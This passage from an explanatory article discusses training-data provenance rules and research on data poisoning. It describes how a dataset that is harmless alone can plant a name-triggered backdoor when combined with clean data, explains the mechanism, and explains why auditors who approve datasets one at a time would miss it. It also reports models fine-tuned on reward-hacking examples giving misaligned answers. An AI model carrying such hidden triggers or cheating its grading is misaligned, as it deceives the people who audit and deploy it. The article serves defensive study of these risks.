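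In the US, the main federal guidance is voluntary. A 2024 guide to secure AI development from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends tracking where a model and its components came from. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, even if the system is free. The law defines developers to include people who substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it, so it could in principle apply to a hobbyist. It is less clear whether an adapter file on its own counts as a "system or service".

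A training-data summary is only a statement by the publisher, and someone distributing malware will either ignore the law or invent a summary.

### Why a true record would not settle safety

Even with a complete, verified record, someone would still have to find any poisoned documents in the training data. It may not be possible to judge each dataset separately, because a dataset that is harmless alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and another model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned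 Michael, and never when it didn't.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose that a model learns how strongly to associate German with the number task (a) and with the name Michael (b). Every poisoned example includes both, so those examples tell it only that:

a + b = 1

Without clean examples, training tends to give most of the credit to the number task, which leaves b, the weight on the name, close to 0. When Michael asks for a short story, there is no number task, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the name or any influence from German, which pushes a, the weight on the task, towards 0. To fit the poisoned examples, b then has to rise towards 1, and the name alone is enough to trigger German.

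The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant cheating on how its work was graded, each with a system prompt that encouraged the cheating. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7% with that prompt but did not rise with a normal one.

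The effect requires a trigger, a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that closely resembles the poisoned data. The language models were also fairly small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the effect is a serious problem for anyone who approves datasets one at a time. An auditor could train one model on the poisoned lists and another on the clean lists, see no German from either, and approve both lists. Testing the combined model would reveal the problem only if the auditor's prompts mentioned Michael.

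Screening the data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Accurate records become much more useful once someone has found a problem. If a popular dataset turns out to be poisoned, a hub could use them to find every fine-tune trained on it and warn the people who downloaded those models. If the 39% figure is representative, the hub would currently miss most of those fine-tunes.
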